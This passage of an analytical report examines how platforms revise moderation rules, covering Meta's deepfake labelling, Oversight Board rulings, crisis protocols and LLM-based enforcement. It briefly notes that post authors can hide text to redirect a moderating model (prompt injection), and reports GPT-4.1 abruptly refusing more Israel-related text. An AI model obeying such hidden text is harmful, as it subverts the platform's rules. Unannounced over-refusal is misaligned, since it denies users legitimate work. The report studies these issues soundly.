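| Proposal | Someone shows that the current wording misses a kind of post | Evidence that the problem is more than one odd post |
| Consultation | Staff ask experts and affected groups | Harms and exceptions that staff had not thought of |
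| Drafting | Staff write the public rule and the guidance for reviewers | Wording that two reviewers will read the same way |
| Translation | Staff put the rule, guidance and notices into other languages | Users and reviewers who can understand the rule |
| Training | Reviewers practise, and engineers adjust the detection models | Fewer wrong decisions after launch |
| Launch | The company puts the rule into force, sometimes after a trial | A last chance to find faults |

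Meta (2023) gave two examples of policy changes in an update on the last quarter of 2022. It allowed more discussion of entheogens, plant-based drugs that people take in religious ceremonies, after a policy development process and a session of its Policy Forum, where staff debate proposed changes. It also revised Facebook's penalty system based on global tests. A penalty system affects everyone who breaks any rule, so a fault in it could easily do more damage than a few months' delay in revising it.

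Companies sometimes launch a measure before it is complete. The Oversight Board asked Meta to show its manipulated-media labels in each user's chosen language. In August 2025, Meta agreed to do this in part, according to *Oversight Board recommendations*, its public table of replies. By then it had been labelling AI content for more than a year.

Consultation, testing and training are justifiably slow, because a mistake in a rule affects every post the rule covers. The time a proposal spends in a queue is harder to defend. Meta sorts its replies to the Oversight Board into five groups, including "Assessing Feasibility". Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, complained that many recommendations had stayed in that group for a long time, a few for more than two years. He also credited Meta with carrying out 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021, in full or in part.

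A company can skip most of the six steps if an existing rule already covers the subject. Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to its list, and later dropped it, without rewriting the rule that the list falls under. The long delays occur when a company has to change the published rule itself.

### Meta's rules on manipulated media since 2020

Meta's rules on edited and AI-made media are unusually well documented, because the Board publishes its rulings and Meta has committed to answering its recommendations within 60 days. The order of events in this table does not show that one caused the next.

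| Date | Event | Time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2020 | Facebook bans certain AI-made videos of people saying things they never said | |
| May 2023 | A user posts an altered video of President Biden | 40 months |
| 5 February 2024 | The Board lets the Biden video stay up but criticises the rule | About 9 months |
| 5 April 2024 | Meta announces that it will mostly label such media instead of removing them | 60 days |
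| May 2024 | Meta starts using the label "Made with AI" | About 1 month |
| July 2024 | Meta renames the label "AI info" | About 2 months |
| September 2024 | Meta changes how it displays the label | About 2 months |
| 15 June 2025 | A Facebook page posts the Haifa video | About 9 months |
| 18 November 2025 | The Board takes the Haifa case; in the same month, a user posts a fake video of a Scottish councillor | 156 days |
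| 10 March 2026 | The Board rules on the Haifa video | 112 days |
| 8 May 2026 | Meta replies to the Board's recommendations | 59 days |
| 17 September 2026 | The Board rules on the councillor video | 132 days |
| 2 December 2026 | Meta announces a stricter labelling rule | 76 days |

The Biden video, which involved no AI and no invented speech, exposed a gap in the 2020 rule. Somebody had looped genuine footage of the president placing an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter so that he seemed to touch her chest inappropriately. The Board agreed that the rule did not cover the clip and told Meta to reconsider the rule.

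The revision lag was about 12 months, counting from the Biden video. About nine of those months passed before the Board ruled, and only three more before the first labels appeared. The lag was five years if counted from May 2019, when a slowed-down video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem drunk spread widely on Facebook. The rule that the company wrote eight months later did not cover that kind of edit either.

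Meta's haste in the final three months caused problems. It applied "Made with AI" to any file that carried an industry signal for AI, and Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* describes how the company then found that it was labelling images with only minor AI edits. Photographers protested. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) pointed out that renaming the label "AI info" did not fix the problem, because a photographer who had used Adobe Photoshop still got the same label as someone who had generated a whole picture. In September, Meta moved the label into a menu if AI had only edited the image. The company had needed three versions in about four months, though a trial with a few hundred photographers would probably have revealed the fault before launch.

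### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted a 23-second video of ruined buildings and smoke. The page presented itself as a news source, although the person who posted the video was in the Philippines. The words "Live now" and the name Haifa appeared over the picture. White birds flew unrealistically through the scene, and several commenters said AI had made the video. The news agency AFP had already identified a nearly identical TikTok video as false and AI-generated.

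Meta had rules for this. Users who posted realistic AI video had to disclose it, and the company had three labels, which the Oversight Board describes in its ruling:

- **AI Info** appears when Meta detects a standard AI signal in a still image, or when the uploader discloses the use of AI.
- **High Risk** is for altered media that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply it.
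- **High Risk AI** has the same conditions, plus reliable signs that someone used AI.

The uploader disclosed nothing, so the video got no AI Info label. Six users reported it nine times, but Meta's software did not rank it high enough for human review. On the day it appeared, another program put it in the queue for outside fact-checkers, who never got to it. The Board noted that this was not unusual, since Meta sends fact-checkers more than they can review.

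Meta's policy teams first looked at the video at least 156 days after it appeared, when the Board had already taken the case. They decided not to label it because too much time had passed for a label to be relevant or urgent. The Board's researchers had found several unlabeled versions of the video on Meta's platforms weeks after the first post.

The copies also show how narrowly Meta applied its fact-checks. When a fact-checker rates one post, Meta extends the rating to identical and nearly identical posts. The Board thought the text added over the Haifa video may have kept Meta from applying AFP's rating to it. It had earlier asked Meta for a separate queue of posts that were similar, but not nearly identical, to fact-checked ones. Meta answered in February 2026, and its table of replies lists the request as work the company already does. A month later, the Board still thought the matching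 was too narrow.

On 10 March 2026, the Board ruled that Meta should have applied the High Risk AI label. It did not require removal, because it saw little risk that the video would lead to violence. Some members thought a label alone was too weak. At the time, Meta's labels did not reduce a post's reach, apart from a pop-up that might discourage people from sharing it. These members wanted Meta to demote such videos or stop recommending them during armed conflicts. A "false" rating from a fact-checker would have had the same effect.

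The ruling came 268 days after the post. By then, the United States and Israel had been at war with Iran for ten days, and a new set of fake videos was circulating. Only 112 of those days came after the Board took the case. The public consultation can't explain much of the delay either, because only six people or organisations sent comments that met the Board's terms.

The Board made seven recommendations, which do not bind Meta. The company answered on 8 May, just within its deadline.

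| Recommendation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| In a crisis, look for dangerous misinformation without waiting for outside partners | Already does this |
| Write a separate Community Standard for AI content | No further action |
| Publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI | Assessing feasibility |
| Show users the Content Credentials attached to a file | Implementing in part |
| Invest in better detection of AI images, audio and video | Implementing in part |
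| Attach provenance data and watermarks to the output of Meta's own AI tools | Implementing in part |
| Apply the two High Risk labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |

The first reply relied partly on what Meta calls "Pre-Reviewed Harmful Claims". Before an event that Meta expects to be critical, its staff consult outside experts and list claims that reviewers can then act on immediately. This gets the slow steps done before the event. Mansour called it a partial step forward because it works only for crises that Meta can predict. A company might prepare claims about polling stations before an election, but it would be unlikely to prepare one about the gates of the Halvern dam.

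The duty to disclose AI video and the High Risk AI label both existed on the day the Haifa video appeared, so none of this was revision lag in the strict sense. But the published rules were incomplete. Users could find a detailed description of the three labels only in the Board's decisions, and Meta told users that they "may" face penalties without explaining which. Meta told the Board that it imposed penalties only after repeated failures, and only when its specialist teams took up a case.

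### The Scottish councillor

The second dispute was about what existing rules meant. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic video of a Labour councillor in Scotland. In it, she appeared to say that she welcomed refugees even if they committed rape, because white people commit rape too. She had not said this, and the sound did not quite match her facial movements. According to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the caption also accused her, without evidence, of tax evasion. The same album contained a real photograph that named several women at a protest against the far right, including the councillor.

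The album drew more than 5,000 views, far fewer than Haifa's 700,000. But 5,000 people may be a large share of those who would ever vote for or against a local councillor. She and another user reported the video. Both appealed when Meta left it up, but no human at the company looked at the post either time. The other user then appealed to the Board.

Meta defended its decision by arguing that the video was a statement about some refugees, which its hate speech rule allows, and not about refugees in general. It thought the video was meant to be funny and pointed to its low engagement. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician* reported that Meta also argued the councillor had not stood in the recent elections, so the video could not be election interference. Meta did not think the video needed an AI label.

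The Board split several ways, as it explained in the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026):

- A majority found that the video accused refugees as a group of sexual crimes, and ordered Meta to remove it as hate speech.
- A minority thought that the video attacked the politician's supposed views, not refugees, and that political speech deserved a higher threshold for removal.
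- On the misinformation rule, a majority would have kept the video up with a High Risk AI label.
- One minority preferred the milder AI Info label. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed* (2026) reports the view that this was familiar political satire, which Meta should not demote.
- A separate minority would have removed the video as misinformation, because the harm was serious and Meta applies so few labels in practice.

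The last argument is the most interesting for rule designers. Those members were willing to accept a harsher rule because they did not expect Meta to enforce the milder one. If a company rarely uses a mild measure that its rules allow, its reviewers must choose between removing a post and doing nothing. The opposite conclusion is also reasonable, since a company that seldom finds the right posts to label may not find the right posts to remove either.

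On the same day, the Board ruled on an AI video that mocked a young Muslim woman who had campaigned for better health education. It showed her announcing an official position she did not hold and giving fitness advice while eating junk food. This case came closer to a real gap in the rules, because Meta removes some "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private people, but the rule did not cover fabricated accounts of what somebody had done, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026). The Board found that the video broke the bullying rule anyway. It also recommended widening the definition to include deepfakes of private individuals saying or doing things they never said or did.

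Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board made nine recommendations across the two rulings and that Meta had 60 days to respond. The Board wanted High Risk labels in more situations, stronger measures against the spread of deceptive AI content, and heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share it. Meta promised to carry out the ruling on the campaigner within seven days and to answer the recommendations later.

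In these three cases, the main problem was that Meta either failed to review a post in time or interpreted its rule differently from the Board. Three cases that the Board picked for their importance cannot show how often a missing rule is to blame, but they do suggest that measuring only the dates of new rules would miss much of the delay. The councillor waited about ten months for a decision under a hate speech rule that existed before she first complained.

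### The labelling rule of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that Facebook and Instagram would stop recommending realistic AI content that lacked a label. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) describes the terms. When Meta detects such a post, it can exclude it from Instagram's Explore section, suggested Reels and feed recommendations, so perhaps only existing followers see it. An account that repeatedly breaks the rule can lose all recommendations. Cartoons and other clearly stylised work need no label, nor do pictures with minimal AI edits, the kind that caused the trouble in 2024.

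Meta already required users to label realistic AI-generated video and audio. It then extended the requirement to still images and attached a definite penalty. An earlier version of its help page gave a picture of a person riding a bull as an example of AI content that needed no label, because the requirement did not apply to images. Meta had been labelling some AI images automatically since May 2024, about 31 months before it asked users to disclose them.

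The rule took effect immediately, but creators may get a notice before they publish if Meta's systems detect signs of AI, and those who lose reach can add the label or ask for a review. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that Instagram admitted its systems "may not always get this right". A mistake under this rule does less harm than a wrongful removal because followers can still see the post.

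The announcement came 535 days after the Haifa video, 267 days after the Board's ruling on it and 76 days after the ruling on the councillor. It resembles what the Board had asked for, because Meta now states a penalty for nondisclosure and removes unlabelled posts from recommendations. But Meta said it acted because users had told it they wanted to know when AI had made something. The company had also been testing a voluntary "AI creator" label for accounts earlier in the year, according to Hypebeast's *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels*. The Board may have influenced the decision, sped it up or had little to do with it, and the dates alone don't show which.

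How much the rule would have changed in the earlier cases depends on detection, because the penalty applies only when Meta notices that a post needs a label. Meta says it cannot label all AI content, and in June 2025 it could not automatically label any video. Instagram labelled most of the fresh AI files in the September 2026 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, so a similar video would have a better chance of being labelled today. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce the rule effectively, because the magazine Futurism has repeatedly found that Meta failed to remove far worse AI videos, including realistic scenes of child abuse.

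Better detection would not remove another limit of the rule, which is that a label restores a post's eligibility for recommendation, whatever the post claims. If the page behind the Haifa video had labelled it, Meta could have recommended it to millions of people as AI content. Most of them would presumably have understood that they were not watching live news, which is the purpose of the label. But some viewers miss labels, and copies of the file on other platforms might not carry one.

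### Changes at other platforms

X acted much faster in 2026, on a narrower problem. In early March, within days of the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran, it announced that creators who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI would lose their share of the platform's advertising income for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again.

The rule targets the incentive to earn money from views by posting fake war footage. Applying it requires establishing only that a video shows armed conflict, that AI made it and that the creator did not disclose this, without determining what happened in the war. That makes the rule quick to write and fairly simple to apply. But propagandists who earn nothing from X have no income to lose, and the rule does not cover video-game footage or old explosions with false captions, which were common in the same war. It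 would not cover the fake newsreader in Halvern either, because a flood is not an armed conflict.

SentiSense's *Meta's Oversight Board Demands Better AI-Content Moderation Policy* (2026) reports that YouTube took a different approach in March 2026, with a tool that helps public figures report fake videos. The tool lets a platform learn of deepfakes sooner but doesn't change what the platform forbids. It would help a politician who had no easy way to complain. The Scottish councillor did complain to Facebook, but no person read her report.

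Counting rule changes would be a poor way to rank these companies, because TikTok's unchanged American guidelines may have been adequate, while X's new penalty was partly a sign that its older rules had not deterred people profiting from the war.

### How Meta's crisis protocol works

Meta created its emergency procedure, the Crisis Policy Protocol, in 2022, after the Board had criticised its improvised suspension of Donald Trump's accounts and asked for a published policy on crises. Once staff designate a country or an event as a crisis, they can use a set of prepared measures that the company calls levers. The protocol is meant to settle in advance what Meta may do, so that in an emergency the company only has to decide whether to start.

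Meta can make the designation very quickly. It designated Iran at the beginning of the June 2025 war. Israel had by then held the status for about 20 months, since the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. An emergency that lasts 20 months has become an ordinary condition, and it is fair to ask whether Meta still reviews the measures that go with the designation.

The designation made no visible difference to how Meta handled the Haifa video. Meta told the Board that the protocol had not changed its automated moderation, and that the video went through the usual models and thresholds. A separate designation, "Trending Event", was meant to help fact-checkers deal with viral claims about the war, and they published several fact-checks before the ceasefire. Meta had fact-checking partners in Israel and the Philippines but none in Iran. The extra resources did not lead anyone to examine a page with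 161,000 followers that was posting fake footage as live news.

The Board recommended a further measure that would pay for staff to search for dangerous falsehoods during a crisis and investigate the accounts that spread them. Meta said it already did this, which is hard to reconcile with the record of this case. Meta may well have had such a process and not used it on the Haifa video, but then the process did not do what the Board was asking for.

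Emergency measures can also loosen rules. Meta bans users from passing on official messages from groups it has designated as dangerous. In a war, one of those groups may control the territory where people live, and its announcements may tell them which roads to avoid. The Board therefore proposed a way for Meta to suspend this ban, or at least the account strikes for violating it, and said Meta must tell the public whenever it did so. In December 2025, Meta replied that it was assessing whether the proposal was feasible.

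### Southport

The protocol failed in a different way after an attacker killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England, on 29 July 2024. A false story that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker spread within hours, and anti-immigrant riots broke out in several towns. Meta activated the protocol in response to the riots and designated the United Kingdom a high-risk location on 6 August, eight days after the attack.

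The Board later examined three Facebook posts that supported the riots and ruled against Meta's decision to leave them up. News Sniffer's *Meta ‘hastily’ changed moderation policy with little regard to impact*, a copy of a Guardian report, quotes the Board's judgement that these steps "were too late", since users had already published all three posts. A Meta spokesperson answered that the company had responded immediately. Both statements could be accurate, because a company can assemble a team on the first day and still take a week to authorise the measures the team needs.

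Compared with ordinary revision, eight days is fast. The other emergency measures so far took a similar time or less.

| Event | Measure | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the US Capitol, 6 January 2021 | Facebook announces a ban on "Stop the Steal" | 5 days |
| Southport attack, 29 July 2024 | Meta designates the UK a high-risk location | 8 days |
| Israeli strikes on Iran, 13 June 2025 | Meta designates Iran a crisis | Almost none |
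| American and Israeli strikes on Iran, 28 February 2026 | X penalises undisclosed AI war videos | Less than a week |

A few days is quick for revising a rule, but even viral Facebook posts get most of their reactions within two days. The false stories from the first evening in Southport had therefore mostly finished spreading well before 6 August. A narrative outlasts any one post, though, so a measure that starts on the eighth day can still limit the versions that appear on the ninth if people are still rioting.

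The third row suggests that slow decisions are only part of the problem. Meta recognised the June 2025 crisis almost at once and already had a suitable label, but it took no action on the video. Once the rule and the emergency status are in place, the remaining delay is in the queue of posts waiting for a reviewer. X's penalty has the same weakness, because somebody has to establish that a war video was made with AI before the company can withhold money.

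### What an emergency measure could do

An emergency measure closes more of the gap if it changes what happens to a post before anyone has reviewed it. Meta already has a modest version of this outside the United States. Some of its systems send possible misinformation to fact-checkers and temporarily demote it until they review it, while others only send it. Whether a post is demoted while it waits depends on which system flagged it, and on the country and language.

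In a declared crisis, a company could switch more posts to the first kind of system. Suppose the platform in Halvern had already spent the 60 days drafting and testing a rule for disasters, under which it stops recommending unconfirmed claims about a named danger for up to 24 hours. At three in the afternoon, staff would only have to add "the Halvern dam and its gates" to the rule. They could do that in an hour without deciding whether version 4 was true.

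The measure would also harm people whose posts are accurate. A resident who posts an honest warning about water in the street is also making an unconfirmed claim about the dam. The company could restore the post's full reach the next day, but that would be too late to help, because of the same half-life that makes a late response to a false story useless. A 24-hour demotion is therefore close to permanent in its effect. Such a measure is easier to justify when the danger is physical, the event is specific and official information is about to arrive. It is much harder to justify for a 12-day war, and harder still for one that lasts for years.

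### The objection to hurried rules

Critics of emergency rules worry that a company writing under pressure will write arbitrary ones. The test that the Board borrows from human rights law guards against this by requiring that a rule restricting speech be clear and accessible enough for people to adjust what they do, and that it not give those who enforce it unlimited discretion. A rule that appears overnight fails the first requirement for everyone who posted the day before. For example, when Facebook removed older posts with the slogan "Stop the Steal", the people who wrote them could not have known in December what the company would decide in January.

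Emergency rules also tend to fit the emergency that prompted them. X, for example, singled out armed conflict in a week when it was in the news. The company also decides which events count as crises, and residents of a country that gets no designation may reasonably wonder why. A temporary measure can outlast its purpose, as Meta's list of COVID-19 claims did, because nobody has a strong reason to remove it.

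Changing rules too quickly can also do harm. In January 2025, Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct, though no emergency required it to hurry, and the Board criticised it for making the changes "hastily". The Board asked Meta to identify how the changes might harm groups at particular risk. In June, more than five months after the new rules came into force, Meta replied that it was assessing whether it could do so. An assessment of possible harms belongs in the consultation step, before new rules take effect.

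The Board made this criticism while also faulting Meta for reacting too slowly to Southport. The two complaints are consistent if creating a measure and using it are treated as separate decisions. A permanent change to what people may say about one another can wait for consultation, but a decision to use prepared measures during a riot cannot, so those measures should be debated beforehand.

A company can meet much of the objection by preparing. It can publish in advance what counts as a crisis and which measures it may then use. It can announce when a measure starts, give it an end date and require a fresh decision to extend it. Users would then know what kind of rule might apply, though not its exact subject. Critics could check afterwards whether the company had treated a flood in Halvern the same way as a flood in a richer place.

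The critics are right that some discretion would remain. But the ordinary process is also arbitrary, in a way that is easier to overlook because it consists of leaving posts alone. Meta said the Haifa video broke no rule partly because no outside partner had complained about it, and nobody read the councillor's complaint because it was stuck in a queue of reports. A prepared emergency rule would give the Halvern staff something to enforce within the hour, though they would still need reviewers or software that could distinguish the story about the gates from a neighbour asking whether it was true.

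## Applying a changed rule with reviewers and language models

A published rule has no effect until the people and software that review posts start applying it, and some rules are never applied. *The Oversight Board says Meta has an AI deepfake problem* describes an advertisement for a gambling app that used a fake video of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário. It drew over 600,000 views and more than 50 reports. Meta had a rule against such scams, but the Board said the company's reviewers were not "empowered" to enforce it.

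Even reviewers with full authority need training in a new rule, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that the training and the corrections that follow can take months. Software must also be made to apply the changed rule, and there are three main ways to do this.

| Method | What staff change | How the software then decides |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a classifier | The labels on thousands of example posts, then the model itself | It scores each post by patterns it learned from the examples |
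| Policy-as-prompt | The text of an instruction | A language model reads the instruction together with the post |
| Retrieval of past cases | The labels on stored decisions | It finds similar past cases and follows the majority |

Suppose the platform in the Halvern example has been demoting all unconfirmed posts about the flood and now decides to exempt posts in which residents describe what they can see, such as "Water is up to my doorstep on Mill Lane". Each method would apply this exemption differently.

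### Retraining a classifier

A classifier is a model that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. It learns from posts that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden, not from the text of the rule, so a change in the rule makes some of those labels wrong.

To add the exemption, staff would first search the old examples for eyewitness posts and relabel them as allowed. Engineers would then retrain the model, test it on posts it had not seen and replace the old version. Most of the human work is labeling. If the rule covers something new, there may be few examples to label, and the posts will spread while staff wait for more.

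Classifiers remain popular because they are cheap to run and give the same post the same score every time. They also work well alongside language models. When OpenAI proposed using GPT-4 for moderation in 2023, it had the large model label posts and then trained a smaller model on those labels to do the daily moderation, according to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*. That removes much of the hand labelling, but the small model still needs retraining after each rule change and will copy the large model's mistakes.

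### Policy-as-prompt

With policy-as-prompt, a company gives a language model the written rule as an instruction and asks it to judge each post. The Halvern platform could add its exemption without retraining the model, by including one sentence in the instruction: "Do not flag first-hand reports of what the author can see."

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) said its method would cut the cycle of changing a policy "from months to hours". Experts and GPT-4 each label the same small set of posts. Where they disagree, staff ask the model to explain its answer and then clarify the wording of the policy. They repeat this until the two sets of labels agree reliably.

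The claim came from the company selling the model, and little outside evidence supported it at the time. Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* reported that OpenAI knew of customers who were using GPT-4 this way but could not name them. OpenAI found that the model did worse than experienced moderators but better than people with light training. By May 2025, Meta was more confident, writing that language models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). Meta used them to clear posts that almost certainly broke no rule.

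Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) provide better independent evidence in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and asked several models to judge them under Bluesky's policy. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags). A perfect F1 is 1.

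On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, 27 of which broke the rules, the best model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60, while Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Gemini caught about 18 of the 27 and wrongly flagged about 15 other posts (precision 0.55, recall 0.67). Bluesky's system caught about three and wrongly flagged none. A platform with ten million similar posts a day would wrongly flag about 150,000 of them using Gemini, so Bluesky might reasonably prefer its own system despite the lower score. The comparison also depends on the researchers' own labels, since no professional moderators took part.

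When the models received only the names and short definitions of the forbidden categories, they flagged far too much. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. This suggests that models do use exceptions, which is encouraging for a change like the Halvern exemption. But Majumdar and colleagues did not change the policy during the test, and they describe the effect of such changes as an open question.

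The researchers also tested Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content under a fixed set of categories. It scored 0.14 under its own categories and 0.24 when they gave it Bluesky's policy instead. The general-purpose model that Meta built it from scored 0.44 with the same policy. Training a model closely on one set of rules apparently makes it harder to redirect with a new instruction.

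### Why a new prompt still takes time

A company can edit a prompt in a minute, but it would be reckless to apply the edit to millions of posts without testing it. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that the real speed of policy-as-prompt depends on how long people from several disciplines take to write, evaluate and trial the new text. They also point out several ways in which a prompt differs from a binding rule:

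- The model's developer sets instructions that take priority over the platform's, so the two can conflict.
- The author of a post can hide text in it that is meant to redirect the model, a trick called prompt injection.
- A model cannot take responsibility for a decision, so users still need a person to whom they can appeal.

The critique is an argument rather than an experiment, and it gives no figures for how long testing takes. Some of the testing should be much faster with a language model than with people. A company that has 5,000 posts with agreed labels can run a new prompt on all of them overnight, whereas YouTube's trials of draft guidance with moderators can last months. But someone has to update the labels first, because they reflect the old rule. That might mean rechecking a few hundred posts about floods for the Halvern exemption, while staff could argue for weeks about the labels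 for a new rule on political speech.

Models also differ in how they apply rules that seem clear. Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 the same full policy. The models' decisions usually matched, but Gemma sometimes labelled a post rude where Qwen applied an exception and labelled it safe. When two of the researchers reviewed these differences, they often could not agree on which model was right. Some testing time is therefore spent finding out that the rule itself is ambiguous, which is useful to know before launch.

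A tested prompt can also stop working as intended if the model behind it changes. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked chatbots to reproduce encyclopedia text on hundreds of topics. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more of the text about Israel, with no announced change in policy. The study covered chatbots' refusals rather than social media posts, but a platform that rents its model could see a similar shift in enforcement without changing its rules.

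### Retrieval of past cases

The third method stores past decisions and treats them as precedents. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe a system called CaseLaw from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. It judges a post in four steps:

1. A model called NoteCap turns the text, images and sound into a structured summary. This contains the post's main claim, its topic and type of expression, and six to eight of its most suspicious original phrases.
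2. A second model converts the summary into an embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that claim matching uses.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in its library.
4. Each of those cases votes for its own label if it is similar enough to the post, and the label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, a person reviews the post.

Each case has its own similarity threshold. If a case's offence is only implied, a post must match it more closely before the case counts toward the decision, which protects innocent posts on the same subject.

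Suppose the Halvern platform's library contains nine cases similar enough to the post about Mill Lane, six labelled "demote" and three labelled "allow". The platform therefore demotes the post. After the exemption, moderators search the library for eyewitness posts and relabel four of the six "demote" cases as "allow". The majority is now seven to two in favour of allowing the post, although nobody has changed the models or the instructions.

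Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women. Twenty moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk. Experts then exempted content such as legal advice and factual accounts of one person's behaviour, which changed the correct label of 10,000 posts. The table gives average precision and recall across the four levels.

| Method | Before the change | After the change |
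|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw, with relabelled cases | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a trained model that also consults past cases | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| General model with a fixed set of past cases | 64.9% / 64.9% | 54.1% / 53.8% |
| General model with instructions only | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |

CaseLaw lost less than two percentage points, while the fine-tuned model lost 11 to 12. But Lu and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the fine-tuned model after the change. If they did not, the drop shows only that the model was out of date, and retraining might have closed much of the gap. The model with instructions lost little because it had no old decisions to follow, but it started from a much lower level. This low starting level seems to contradict the good results on Bluesky, though the task here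 was harder, since it had four risk levels and the hostility was often only implied.

The experiment also leaves out how long the relabelling took. CaseLaw's library held 40,000 of the posts, so if the changed labels were spread evenly, about 8,000 cases needed new ones. At one minute each, that is 133 hours of work, or just under seven hours each for 20 moderators. A company could plausibly finish in a working day, plus the time to find the affected cases and check the new labels. That would be much faster than months, and adding moderators would shorten it further, though it would not shorten most of the steps in drafting a rule.

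The method works less well for a new kind of post. The exemptions in the test applied to familiar content with many precedents. When Lu and colleagues cut the library from 40,000 cases to 1,000, the average F1 fell from 83.8% to 64.0%. It also fell to 69.5% when three-quarters of the cases belonged to groups of near-duplicates. A viral rumour produces thousands of copies of a few posts, so staff would have to choose varied examples for the library rather than add everything they remove.

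Platforms can also show precedents to a language model, but this is more expensive. Majumdar and colleagues gave models ten examples of each kind of violation and ten safe posts instead of the detailed policy. Gemini's F1 was 0.59 with the examples and 0.60 with written instructions, effectively a tie given that there were only 27 harmful posts to find. But the examples made open models over six times slower and raised the cost of using GPT-5.6 by a factor of 32.

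Typical violations worked best as examples, while the violations most similar to the post made the models flag too many posts. CaseLaw also relies on the most similar cases, but its library includes safe posts that resemble harmful ones. The ten safe posts in the Bluesky test were general examples, so the models probably treated any post that resembled a violation as one.

### Meta's shift to AI review

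Meta has publicly gone furthest in replacing reviewers. In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems for enforcement and rely less on outside contractors. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising a Financial Times report, says that language models had already replaced about half of all requests for human review. Meta planned to raise this above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

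Meta reported impressive early results for its new systems, but none of them concerned misinformation. One system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details that no team had caught before. Meta also says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages previously.

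Meta later said that its AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when they enforce against violating content, and find 10% more violations (statement quoted in full in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The statement gives no breakdown by language or by rule. Social Media Today quotes Meta's earlier estimate that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook were correct. If human reviewers were wrong in 100,000 of a million removals, 13% fewer mistakes would leave 87,000. That is a real improvement, but results could easily get worse for one language or one kind of post while the average got better.

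In November, Meta employees told the Guardian about "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the passage quoted by Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*. They said that the AI systems missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. Harrison Dupré adds that one employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

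bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports a figure that seems to support them. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. This is weak evidence about AI, because more people may have started reporting takedowns to the group, some of the accounts may have broken the rules, and the figures do not show whether a person or a model made each decision.

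Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute. The employees' accounts are anonymous and come during mass layoffs, while Meta's figures come from its own tests. Both could be right, because a system can process many languages without understanding their jokes and slang as well as local reviewers would, and so still make frequent mistakes outside English.

Meta's figures provide very little evidence about how AI handles changed rules. The company stressed that its Community Standards were not changing, so the tests measured how well AI applies existing rules. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) does say that the new systems should respond faster to real-world events. It also says that each model must consistently outperform current methods in several phases of testing before it makes real decisions, which is a sensible precaution but takes time.

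The loss of experienced staff could lengthen the delay. According to The Decoder, Meta trains its models on past decisions by human reviewers. After a rule changes, those decisions are partly out of date, and the company needs people who understand the new rule to make new ones and check the results. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* says that the company is starting to use AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If the measuring model misapplies a new rule in the same way as the enforcing model, the reports will not show the error. The same document says that a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025. Meta does not say that a language model caused it, but the incident illustrates how quickly automation can spread an error.

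### Why breaking news is harder than nudity

Nearly all the evidence that language models can moderate well concerns content whose offence is visible in the post. None of the nine Bluesky labels covers false claims, and CaseLaw's main test concerned gender hostility. A model can recognise nudity from the picture alone. It may need to understand slang, irony and history to recognise hate speech, but most of that background existed before its training ended.

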